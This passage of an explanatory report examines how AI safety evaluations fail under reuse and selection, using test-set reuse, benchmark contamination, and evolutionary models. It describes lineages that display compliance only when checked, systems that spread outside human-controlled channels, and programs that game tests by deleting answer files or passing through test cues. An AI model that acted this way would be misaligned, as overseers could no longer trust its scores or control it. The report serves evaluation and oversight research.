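| D | 98% | 92% | 3.9 points | 92.4% | 0 |
| E | 95% | 95% | – | None | 0 |

A developer whose practice scores are accurate can query the safety test a huge number of times, because the budget shrinks only when a candidate has overfitted to the practice scenarios.

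Dwork and colleagues tried Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated examples with 10,000 random attributes each and gave them random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. An imaginary analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both the training set and the holdout set of 10,000 examples, then combined them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about four points, the threshold they had set. When they added 20 attributes that did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

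The formal guarantee needs far more data than this experiment used. Suppose an operator wants to answer 100 questions with a budget of five and be 95% confident that every answer is within ten points of the truth. About seven million hidden examples would be enough, by the paper's theorem. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. An operator with a few hundred hidden scenarios could still sensibly use the algorithm, but couldn't claim its guarantee.

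A threshold of four points is also coarse for a safety test. If a candidate misbehaves in 1% of practice scenarios and 4% of hidden ones, the algorithm will usually return the practice score, and the operator will think the candidate four times safer than it is.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm for machine-learning competitions, such as those on the platform Kaggle, where entrants submit predictions again and again and a public leaderboard shows their best score. The Ladder publishes a new error rate only if it beats the published best by more than a fixed step $\eta$, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. With a step of one percentage point, and misconduct as the error, a run might look like this:

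| Candidate | Misconduct on the test | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2% | 8% |
| B | 7.6% | 8% |
| C | 9.5% | 8% |
| D | 6.7% | 7% |
| E | 6.2% | 7% |
| F | 5.4% | 5% |

The published figure can fall on at most about $1/\eta$ occasions, here 100, however many candidates the developer submits, so the developer can't exploit small fluctuations. With exact scores, the worst-case error for $k$ submissions grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, so a hundred times as many submissions can make it ten times as large. With a well-chosen step, the Ladder's error is at most about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which barely grows as $k$ increases.

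Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size and publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds its standard error. Under the boosting attack, it showed only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but not that it was needed there.

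The Ladder's protection weakens if one developer enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company would have this problem, even with no team cheating, if its product teams each had their own Ladder on the same safety test and shared what they learned.

Another drawback of using the Ladder for promotions is that it estimates how good the best candidate so far is, rather than the current one. In the example, candidate C is worse than A, but the published figure is still 8%. An operator who wants to know about the current candidate has to treat a repeated figure as a refusal.

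### ImageNet and Kaggle

The worst cases in the theory occur only when someone cleverly combines earlier answers, as in the boosting attack. Developers rarely do this, so researchers have measured how much damage ordinary reuse causes.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues studied ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition tests that developers had used heavily for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set. The models' rankings hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% but still came third on the new one.

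The better models, which were generally the later ones, lost less accuracy on the new tests. If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a statistical bias in how the replication had controlled for difficulty. Correcting it explained most of an 11.7-point drop on ImageNet, leaving 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

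These results are more reassuring for someone choosing between models than for someone applying a fixed threshold. On the CIFAR-10 trend, a model that scored 95% on the old test would score about 88% on the new one. A promotion rule that required 90% would approve the model on the old test and reject it on the new one, even though both tests were built the same way and the model ranked the same on both.

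Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it splits each test at random into a public part, whose scores entrants see during the competition, and a private part that decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of substantial overfitting, even in one with over 35,000. Among the top 10% of submissions in the most popular competitions, the overall trend showed a gap of at most about one point between public and private accuracy. Many of the gaps were larger than chance would predict, especially for top submissions, so reuse probably had a small effect.

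Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had much larger gaps. One had split its data in a non-random way. Two others had private test sets of 100 and 209 items, and another had a public set of only 90. The last had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these gaps as overfitting through reuse, since noise or a faulty split can also produce a gap. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against such overfitting.

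Automated tuning of training settings shows a similar pattern. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of runs, tuning to a validation score did no harm. In the rest, averaging the score over many splits of the data greatly reduced the harm.

Researchers have several explanations for why reuse does less damage than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives a developer far fewer than a thousand chances at a lucky score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that having more possible answers also reduces the damage. Learning that one of a thousand possible answers is wrong reveals little about which is right. Blum and Hardt suggest that many people use the holdout set only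 to see whether a new model is clearly better than the last, and so follow something like the Ladder without knowing it.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and chooses the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could privately test many variants there and publish only the best score. Meta tested at least 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

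To test the effect of chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with the same margin of error, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

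Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and objects that the study's simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. The objection to the simulation seems fair, because the study reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

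New votes remove luck, but not an advantage that comes from adapting to the voters. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. A model trained this way would probably keep its advantage however many votes came in, because new voters ask similar things and like similar answers.

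### Exposed and faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. It was a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI advised against using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on its problems or solutions.

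The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI wondered whether the remaining problems were hard or broken. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

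Those percentages amount to about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed the faulty tests would score about 84%, only three points above the best score. A model could score higher, since a faulty test may accept some correct solutions and reject others. But near that level, a model can gain by having seen the solution that the test accepts. A developer who releases the highest scorer is then partly selecting for exposure to the benchmark.

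Selection, contamination and bad test items can all make a score misleading, but they respond differently to new test items:

| Cause | Example | What new items of the same kind would do |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of a lucky candidate | Identical copies on Chatbot Arena | Remove the advantage |
| Contamination by the test items | SWE-bench Verified problems in training data | Remove the advantage |
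| Training on similar material | Arena data used for fine-tuning | Leave most of the advantage |
| Faulty items | Tests that reject correct code | Leave the error, unless the writers fix the fault |

An operator who blames every bad score on reuse may spend money on new scenarios that have the same faults as the old ones.

### Whether safety tests hold up as well

Safety tests are usually much smaller than the tests that held up well under reuse. Suppose 20 candidates all misbehave in 5% of situations. On a test with 10,000 scenarios, the best-scoring candidate would misbehave in about 4.6% of them. On a test with 200, the best-scoring candidate would misbehave in only about 2.4%, and the developer might think it was twice as safe as the others.

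A test can also have fewer independent scenarios than its size suggests. Developers often generate hundreds of scenarios from a few templates, and such a test may resemble the 4,000 recordings from seven people more than it resembles 4,000 independent items. Safety tests also often have just two outcomes, so they lack the protection that many possible answers provide.

In the Kaggle competitions, making real progress was easier than overfitting substantially. The reverse may be true for safety, at least when a developer trains on scenarios that resemble the test. In the experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on near-copies of a safety test reduced misconduct on that test but not on a broader held-out audit.

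Kaggle's random split also omits the most important comparison for agents, which is between how they behave in tests and how they behave at work. An agent that is careful only when it encounters test-like cues will do equally well on old and new test scenarios, so the operator will see no gap between the two scores.

It is also less clear what safety tests measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared the safety scores of many language models with their general capability. On many safety benchmarks the two were strongly correlated, so a developer could appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

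A different problem is that safety tests often disagree with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models consistently, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. The study also tried to predict models' individual answers from one trait shared by all benchmarks with the same label. Using a separate trait for each benchmark improved the predictions nearly three times as much for safety as for capability, though both improvements were small.

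Noise may explain part of this disagreement. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at only 0.5 even if they measure the same thing. Safety may also be harder to define. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety depends on users and context as well as on the system, and that the same ability that lets a model teach chemistry can help someone cause harm. Two teams could therefore write sensible tests and still disagree about which model is safer.

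*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that three broad safety benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models differently. The strongest correlation it found was 0.72 across 19 models, between one of these benchmarks, AgentHarm, and a separate jailbreak test. Both tests score whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement is little evidence about other kinds of safety. The correlation between AgentHarm and another benchmark, R-Judge, was −0.64 with only seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but it was 0.02 with 18 models.

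The ImageNet result was reassuring because a second test, built in the same way, ranked the models in almost the same order. A developer who picks the best of 18 agents on one of these safety benchmarks can't assume that the same agent would come first on another. Checking the winner on a second benchmark is still worthwhile, because the two rankings differ enough that a good result there adds information. But if the winner does badly, the developer has to work out whether the first score was lucky or the two benchmarks measure different things.

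## Selection across generations of models

Charles Ofria, who studies digital evolution at Michigan State University, once tried to stop a population of small computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. The programs ran faster, and so copied themselves faster, if they performed certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations, separately from the benefits of those tasks. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

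This worked for a while, but copying rates began to rise again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) reports that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Mutants that copied themselves quickly everywhere else therefore appeared not to copy themselves at all. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. That helped, but copying rates still rose, because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then benefit from the task in the normal environment.

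Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage as the organisms ran and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. A mutant could still pass a single test by luck, but its faster copying then showed up in its lineage's record.

The organisms were far too simple to plan how to pass the test. Some mutants happened to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs, and the test deleted the fast replicators that didn't. The organisms first passed by responding to test-like cues, and after Ofria removed those cues, they passed by chance.

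The same collection describes GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution, giving more offspring to programs that pass more tests. In one trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and every candidate then got a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues selected surprising stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

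### What inheritance adds

Evolution requires copying, variation among the copies, and some variants leaving more copies than others. Lines of AI models can meet all three conditions. A developer may start a new model from the weights of a promoted one, or reuse its data or training recipe. New data and settings make the new model different from its parent. Models that pass their checks have more successors than models that don't.

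Inheritance matters because a lucky result doesn't pass to the next generation, while a habit that helps a model pass does. The earlier calculation for the best scorer divided a candidate's score into safety and luck. Across generations, the score needs a third part:

$$M=G+H+\varepsilon.$$

Here $G$ is safety, $\varepsilon$ is luck, and $H$ stands for inherited habits that raise the score without making the model safer. If the three are independent and normally distributed, then

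$$E[G\mid M]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}M,\qquad E[H\mid M]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}M.$$

Suppose safety, luck, and habits that raise the score without improving safety all vary equally, and a developer promotes a candidate that scores 3 points above average. On average, each of the three contributes one of those points. The candidate's successors inherit its safety and habits but not its luck, so they start 2 points above the old average. If this happens five times, with new variation each time, the average score rises by 10 points, but only 5 of those come from safety. Retesting every generation corrects for luck but doesn't remove the 5 points that come from habits.

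Repeated selection raises these models' scores. It also makes the models safer, by an amount that depends on how much of the inherited difference in scores comes from safety. The gain in safety shrinks if the habits that raise scores tend to reduce safety, and when $\mathrm{Cov}(G,H)$ is below $-\mathrm{Var}(G)$, safety falls from one generation to the next while scores keep rising.

A line can also inherit a tendency to gamble. Suppose one of Ofria's mutants performs a task half the time and copies itself 10% faster when it does, so that it is 5% faster on average. Half of such mutants fail the test. But if the survivors' descendants face no further test, then after 100 generations each surviving line has grown about 130 times as much as its slower rivals, so failing half of the mutants makes very little difference to the population.

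### How a harsher penalty can favour display

An operator might respond to bad conduct with harsher consequences for failed checks. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when this helps. They treat people and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth. A generation of AI systems is one cycle of training and deployment, which they assume lasts three months to a year.

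In the model, a self-directed system puts all its resources into spreading itself, while a compliant one gives up a fraction $c$ of its growth to do something useful for people. An evaluator judges each system and is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. A system judged self-directed loses a fraction $\pi$ of its copies, for example because people limit its deployment or withhold computing power. Systems can respond to this penalty in two other ways, which makes four types in total. The growth factor is the number of copies in the next generation for each copy in this one, and $m$ is its value when a system gives up no growth and loses no copies to penalties.

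| Type | Behaviour | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Serves its own spread and usually gets the penalty | $m[1-(1-\epsilon)\pi]$ |
| Compliant | Behaves well at cost $c$, and sometimes gets the penalty by mistake | $m(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi)$ |
| Display | Is self-directed, but looks compliant at cost $c_D$ | $m(1-c_D)$ |
| Escape | Spreads outside the channels people control, at cost $c_E$ | $m(1-c_E)$ |

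The type with the highest growth factor eventually takes over. For compliance to beat self-direction, it needs

$$(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi)>1-(1-\epsilon)\pi.$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in $\pi$ gives a lower limit on the penalty:

$$\pi>\pi_L=\frac{c}{1-2\epsilon+c\epsilon}.$$

Compliance must also beat the cheaper of the other two types, so $(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi)$ has to exceed $1-\min\{c_D,c_E\}$. That gives an upper limit:

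$$\pi<\pi_U=\frac{\min\{c_D,c_E\}-c}{\epsilon(1-c)}.$$

In Lo and Zhao's example, the cost is 0.10 for compliance, 0.15 for display and 0.20 for escape, and the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time. These values give a lower limit of $0.10/0.81$, or about 0.123, and an upper limit of $0.05/0.09$, or about 0.556. The next table lists each type's growth factor divided by $m$.

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
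|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 (wins) | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 (wins) | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 (wins) |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Display grows at the same rate whatever the penalty. It wins under the harshest penalty because compliant systems do worse there. The evaluator wrongly judges one in ten of them to be self-directed, and each system it misjudges loses 90% of its copies.

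Display doesn't require deliberate deception, because a type is just a behaviour that successors inherit. Suppose one line of models has learned to be careful in situations that resemble the checks, because its developers used part of their training budget on such situations. The line passes and gets more successors than a line that is careful everywhere but sometimes fails the checks by mistake. No model in either line has to know that a check exists. Lo and Zhao call this a form of Goodhart's law.

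A gate that allows no successors to a candidate that fails has a penalty of 1. In the example, compliant systems would then grow at 0.81 and display systems at 0.85. Gates of this kind are common in proposals for trust escalation, so the upper limit could matter in practice, but it is sensitive to the error rate:

| Evaluator's error rate | Penalties at which compliance wins |
|---|---|
| 5% | Any above 0.110 |
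| 10% | 0.123 to 0.556 |
| 20% | 0.161 to 0.278 |
| 30% | None |

The upper limit also depends on the assumption that the evaluator never catches display, which is probably too pessimistic for most real checks. If the evaluator caught display just 5% of the time, half as often as it wrongly judges a compliant system, display's growth factor would be $0.85(1-0.05\pi)$, and compliance would win at every penalty above 0.123. So in this example, harsh penalties backfire only if the evaluator almost never catches display. That may be the case for a check that has already guided several rounds of repair, because the remaining bad behaviour is mostly what the check misses. And if display reduces growth less than compliance does before penalties, display that is never caught wins whatever the penalty.

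Lo and Zhao also ask what happens when penalties end, as they might when an operator decides that it trusts a line of models enough. If most systems only display compliance by then, people can discover that most are self-directed even if the systems themselves haven't changed. Real compliance can also become less common. If it reduces growth by 5% per generation and people treat all systems alike, the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its earlier value after 50 generations.

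Good conduct can survive without penalties if people keep rewarding it. In the main part of the model, a failure sometimes hits every system in a lineage at once, and people then restore the systems that have helped them. Suppose such failures occur in 2% of generations, helping people reduces growth by 10%, people never restore the wrong systems, and the systems can't restore themselves. Selection then favours lineages that help people only 20% of the time.

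### A simulated population of models

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, tests selection by score on a simulated population. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. Its alignment signal determines how it affects the model's test score, and its value is the good or harm it does in the world. A model's score $F$ is an average of the signals of the beliefs that the test questions activate. Each model in the next generation then has model $i$ as its parent with probability

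$$p_i=\frac{e^{\beta F_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta F_j}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the score matters. In the simplest version, a child is an exact copy of its parent. Value affects copying only through its correlation with the signal, $\rho$.

Eicher calls a belief "deceptive" if its signal is positive and its value is negative, meaning that it scores well but does harm. The word does not imply an intent to deceive, since nothing in the simulation has intentions.

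Eicher ran each setting 50 times. As the correlation between signal and value rose from 0 to 1, the final share of deceptive beliefs fell from about 35% to zero, and the average value rose from −0.03 to 0.40. The average test score, however, stayed between 0.39 and 0.43. A developer who saw only the scores could not have told the population selected with a perfect test from the one selected with a test uncorrelated with value.

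Selection did increase the deceptive share when the test was uninformative. For beliefs drawn from this distribution, the share at the start is

$$\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi},$$

which is 25% at a correlation of zero. It ended at 34.7%. But the average value stayed close to zero, where it had started, because selection removed low-scoring beliefs whether they were useful or harmful. The population did about as much harm as before, but more of the harm came from beliefs that scored well. Something similar happened to the developer in the earlier example who repaired mostly the flaws that the tests could find.

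Another of Eicher's results is less alarming than it looks, because it compares two figures that measure different things. In a later version, beliefs come from three clusters: benign (high signal, high value), neutral (slightly positive on both) and deceptive (high signal, negative value). When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 31.8%, which Eicher describes as a rise. But the 10% is the share of beliefs from one cluster, while the 31.8% is the share of all beliefs with a positive signal and a negative value. Some beliefs from the other clusters fit that description from the start.

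The size of the real increase depends on how widely each cluster spreads. Suppose the other two clusters supply equal numbers of beliefs, and signal and value vary independently within each cluster, with the same standard deviation, between 0.3 and 1. Then 23% to 26% of all beliefs are deceptive before any selection. Selection raises that share from about a quarter to just under a third, which is still worth attention but much less than a tripling.

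When models were copied exactly, stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner. In the simplest version, the final share of deceptive models stayed between 19% and 21% whatever the strength of selection. Exact copying creates no new variants, so selection can act only on the differences among the original models, which soon disappear.

Mutation removes that limit by sometimes replacing some of a child's beliefs with random ones. With three clusters and strong selection, the average score reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. The models did not become more valuable. With mutation, their average value was −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection, a small difference that may not mean much, unlike the large gain in score. Each generation introduced new ways to score well, and selection kept them whether or not they were useful for anything else.

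Eicher then tried several ways of improving the evaluation. One replaced test questions over time, partly to target deceptive beliefs that had become common. Another gradually raised the correlation between signal and value, as if evaluators were improving. A combined scenario used both, along with mutation.

| Change from the baseline | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the test questions | No clear change (+0.010) | −0.060 |
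| Improving the evaluator | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, with mutation | No clear change (−0.006) | +0.122 |

Surprisingly, new questions alone made things worse. Eicher suggests they may temporarily disrupt the population. The scoring rule may be a simpler explanation. A deceptive belief has a positive signal, so a question that activates it raises the model's score. Asking more about such beliefs can therefore reward them, unless the evaluator also gets better at judging the answers.

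The combined scenario had the best results and lowered the deceptive share by 0.087, about twice as much as the improved evaluator alone. Eicher concludes that it also improved the test score, but the statistical test shows no such gain. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so mutation and a better evaluator might account for most of the benefit without the new questions. The simulation also assumes that evaluators improve, whereas real evaluators would have the difficult task of finding out which high-scoring behaviour does harm.

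### Losing good conduct in later training

So far, each line of models has faced one kind of pressure at a time, but real models often go through several kinds of training in turn. A model that behaves well may next enter a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether it finished the task. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how long the good behavior lasts.

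One of their examples is an assistant that receives a request for a document it should never share. It can finish the task by sending the document, or follow the rule by withholding it. In the first phase, people reward withholding every time the situation comes up, which happens $n_H$ times. In the sandbox, the scorer rewards sending every time. The assistant learns by counting. If it starts with one imaginary experience of each kind, then after $n$ experiences in the sandbox it breaks the rule with probability

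$$\frac{1+n}{2+n_H+n}.$$

This reaches one half when $n=n_H$, so it takes as much sandbox experience to reverse the conduct as it took to teach it. The first violation comes much sooner. When $n_H$ is large, the chance of a violation on the $j$th occasion is roughly $j/n_H$. These chances add up to about $n^2/(2n_H)$ over $n$ occasions, so

$$P(\text{no violation in } n \text{ occasions})\approx e^{-n^2/(2n_H)}.$$

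Setting this to one half gives $n\approx\sqrt{2n_H\ln 2}$. Teaching the rule a hundred times as long therefore delays the first violation only about tenfold:

| Times people rewarded the rule | Sandbox experiences until the assistant usually breaks it | Experiences until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Those figures are for someone who watches one decision on each occasion. If 100 copies of the assistant are at work and someone checks them all, a first violation is likely by the fourth occasion, even after 1,000 lessons.

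Most operators check much less than that, so an assistant could behave somewhat worse and still pass. After 1,000 lessons and ten sandbox experiences, this assistant breaks the rule about 1.1% of the time. It would pass a check that requires 100 runs without a violation about one time in three. If the operator then returns the assistant to the same sandbox, its violation rate keeps rising while its record still shows a pass.

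The result depends heavily on how much weight the assistant gives to older experiences. The assistant above weights all its experiences equally. Brennan and colleagues also consider one that, after each experience, moves its probability of breaking the rule a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. Seven sandbox experiences are then enough to reverse its behaviour, however many times people had taught it the rule.

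A similar difference appeared in small neural networks that learned to predict which action the environment would reward. The networks entered the sandbox after about 139 lessons in each situation. One network kept training on its whole history along with the new examples, a practice called replay. After about 21 sandbox experiences per situation, it broke the rule 12% of the time, close to the 14% the formula predicts. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four experiences.

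Replay also preserved bad habits. When the sandbox came first, with about 14 experiences per situation, the network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 139 lessons from people. The network without replay fell below that rate within about 30 generations, before most situations had come up.

Training a new model from an older model's weights without the older model's safety data is closer to the case without replay, so the new model may lose conduct that the older one had learned. But agents in an experiment described earlier kept most of a safety gain through later training for helpfulness. The sandbox here is harsher because it rewards breaking the rule every time the situation comes up, whereas ordinary training for helpfulness may seldom force a choice between finishing a task and behaving well.

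### How fast a line of models could change

Selection of the kind Lo and Zhao describe can be very slow. In their example with a penalty of 0.9, display outgrows compliance by less than 4% per generation. If display starts with one system for every 99 compliant ones, it needs about 124 generations to catch up, or 31 to 124 years at one to four generations a year. Selection is slower still in their own simulations of what happens after penalties end. In three cases where people went on favouring helpful systems to some extent, conduct typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to its long-run level.

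A developer can change a line of models much faster by choosing a single parent for each generation. In the earlier example of a scoring fault, the chance that a faulty score wins a field of 20 is 18%. If each winner becomes the parent of the next 20 candidates, and they inherit whatever behaviour triggers the fault, the chance that the line has picked up the behaviour is 63% after five rounds and 87% after ten. Once the line has the behaviour, every candidate gets an excellent score, so comparing scores within the line no longer reveals a problem.

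The example assumes that developers leave the fault in place and never look beyond the scores. Real developers inspect their models, repair them and sometimes start again from new weights, any of which can keep later models from inheriting the fault. Ofria also noticed that something was wrong and changed his test twice.

Nobody has measured any of these models' parameters on deployed AI systems. The parameters include how much a system loses through compliance and display, how often evaluators make each kind of mistake, how closely scores follow real value, and how many rounds of task-only training it takes to undo a rule. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, and Brennan and colleagues propose a language-model experiment to measure how quickly learned conduct reverses.

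In the near-copy experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on ethical advice improved the model's conduct more than training on ten times as many tokens of good actions in near-copies of the tests. At least in that case, making the model better behaved does not seem to have taken more resources than making it look better on the tests. The comparison is rough, because training tokens are not the same as the lost growth in Lo and Zhao's model, and the advice took more work to write.

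## Why a clean record at one level may not carry over to the next

Suppose a deployment agent has handled 100 releases, each reaching at most 20% of a service's traffic, without a policy violation. Its operator then promotes it to act on all the traffic for several services, with wider permissions and less supervision. It may now take more actions in a week than in its whole trial. Its clean record comes from the more limited conditions before the promotion. Even if the tasks stayed the same, the larger number of actions would make that record less reassuring.

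### Forecasts from a clean record

An agent that violates policy with probability $p$ on each run has a $(1-p)^{100}$ chance of completing 100 runs without a violation, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%. So 100 clean runs put an upper limit of about 3% on the violation rate, at 95% confidence. An agent at that limit would commit about 300 violations in its next 10,000 runs.

The operator may want a forecast instead of a limit. Assume that before the trial every violation rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After $m$ clean runs, the chance that the next $n$ are all clean is

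$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{m+n}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{m}\,dp}=\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}.$$

For an agent with 100 clean runs, this gives:

| Further runs | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same kind of rule for software that runs continuously. If an assessor knows only that a program has run for some period without failure, it has a 50:50 chance of running for that long again. An assessor who wants a 50:50 chance of a billion hours without failure would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

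Littlewood and Strigini also estimated how likely a software development method is to succeed again, given its record. If it has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. By this rule, if a developer's last five models all turned out safe, the next one made with the same recipe has about a 14% chance of being unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini consider the rule's assumptions probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) raises a similar problem with forecasts of what future AI models will be able to do. Evaluators could gain confidence in their forecasts by building up a track record, but none existed when the paper was written, and there may be few generations of models before dangerous ones arrive.

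Fixing faults as they appear improves a system, but with diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A trial of one copy would almost certainly miss such a fault, but 5,000 copies would run into it about once a year.

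Longer runs have the same effect as more runs. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step. It has about an 82% chance of completing 100 runs of 20 steps without a violation. If it is then promoted to projects of 5,000 steps, it will break a rule in about 39% of them.

### What the operator knew before the trial

A uniform prior is pessimistic for most agents. It assigns the same probability to a violation rate of 80% to 90% as to one below 10%, and an operator who has tested an agent usually knows that the lower rate is more likely. But any other knowledge the operator relies on has to be good. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure. To get those odds, the assessor essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

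In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) studied how quickly a company can safely expand a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Their method requires only one prior judgement, the probability $P$ that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. They assume nothing about how often a faulty system would fail, and calculate the worst case.

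In the worst case, all the remaining doubt falls on a single failure rate, low enough that a faulty system could easily have survived the trial but high enough to cause a mishap soon afterwards. Let $x$ be the chance that this faulty system survives the trial, and let the future period be $k$ times as long as the trial. The chance of no mishap in that period is then at least

$$\min_{0<x<1}\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x}.$$

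Bishop and colleagues list the prior confidence an operator needs for various targets:

| Future work, as a multiple of the clean record | Needed for 90% confidence | Needed for 95% confidence | Needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An operator who starts out 82% sure that an agent has no relevant fault can, after 100 clean runs, be 95% sure that the next 100 will also be clean. But to be 95% sure that the next 10,000 will be clean, the operator must have started out about 95% sure that the agent had no such fault, so the 100 clean runs add almost nothing.

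### When gradual exposure is justified

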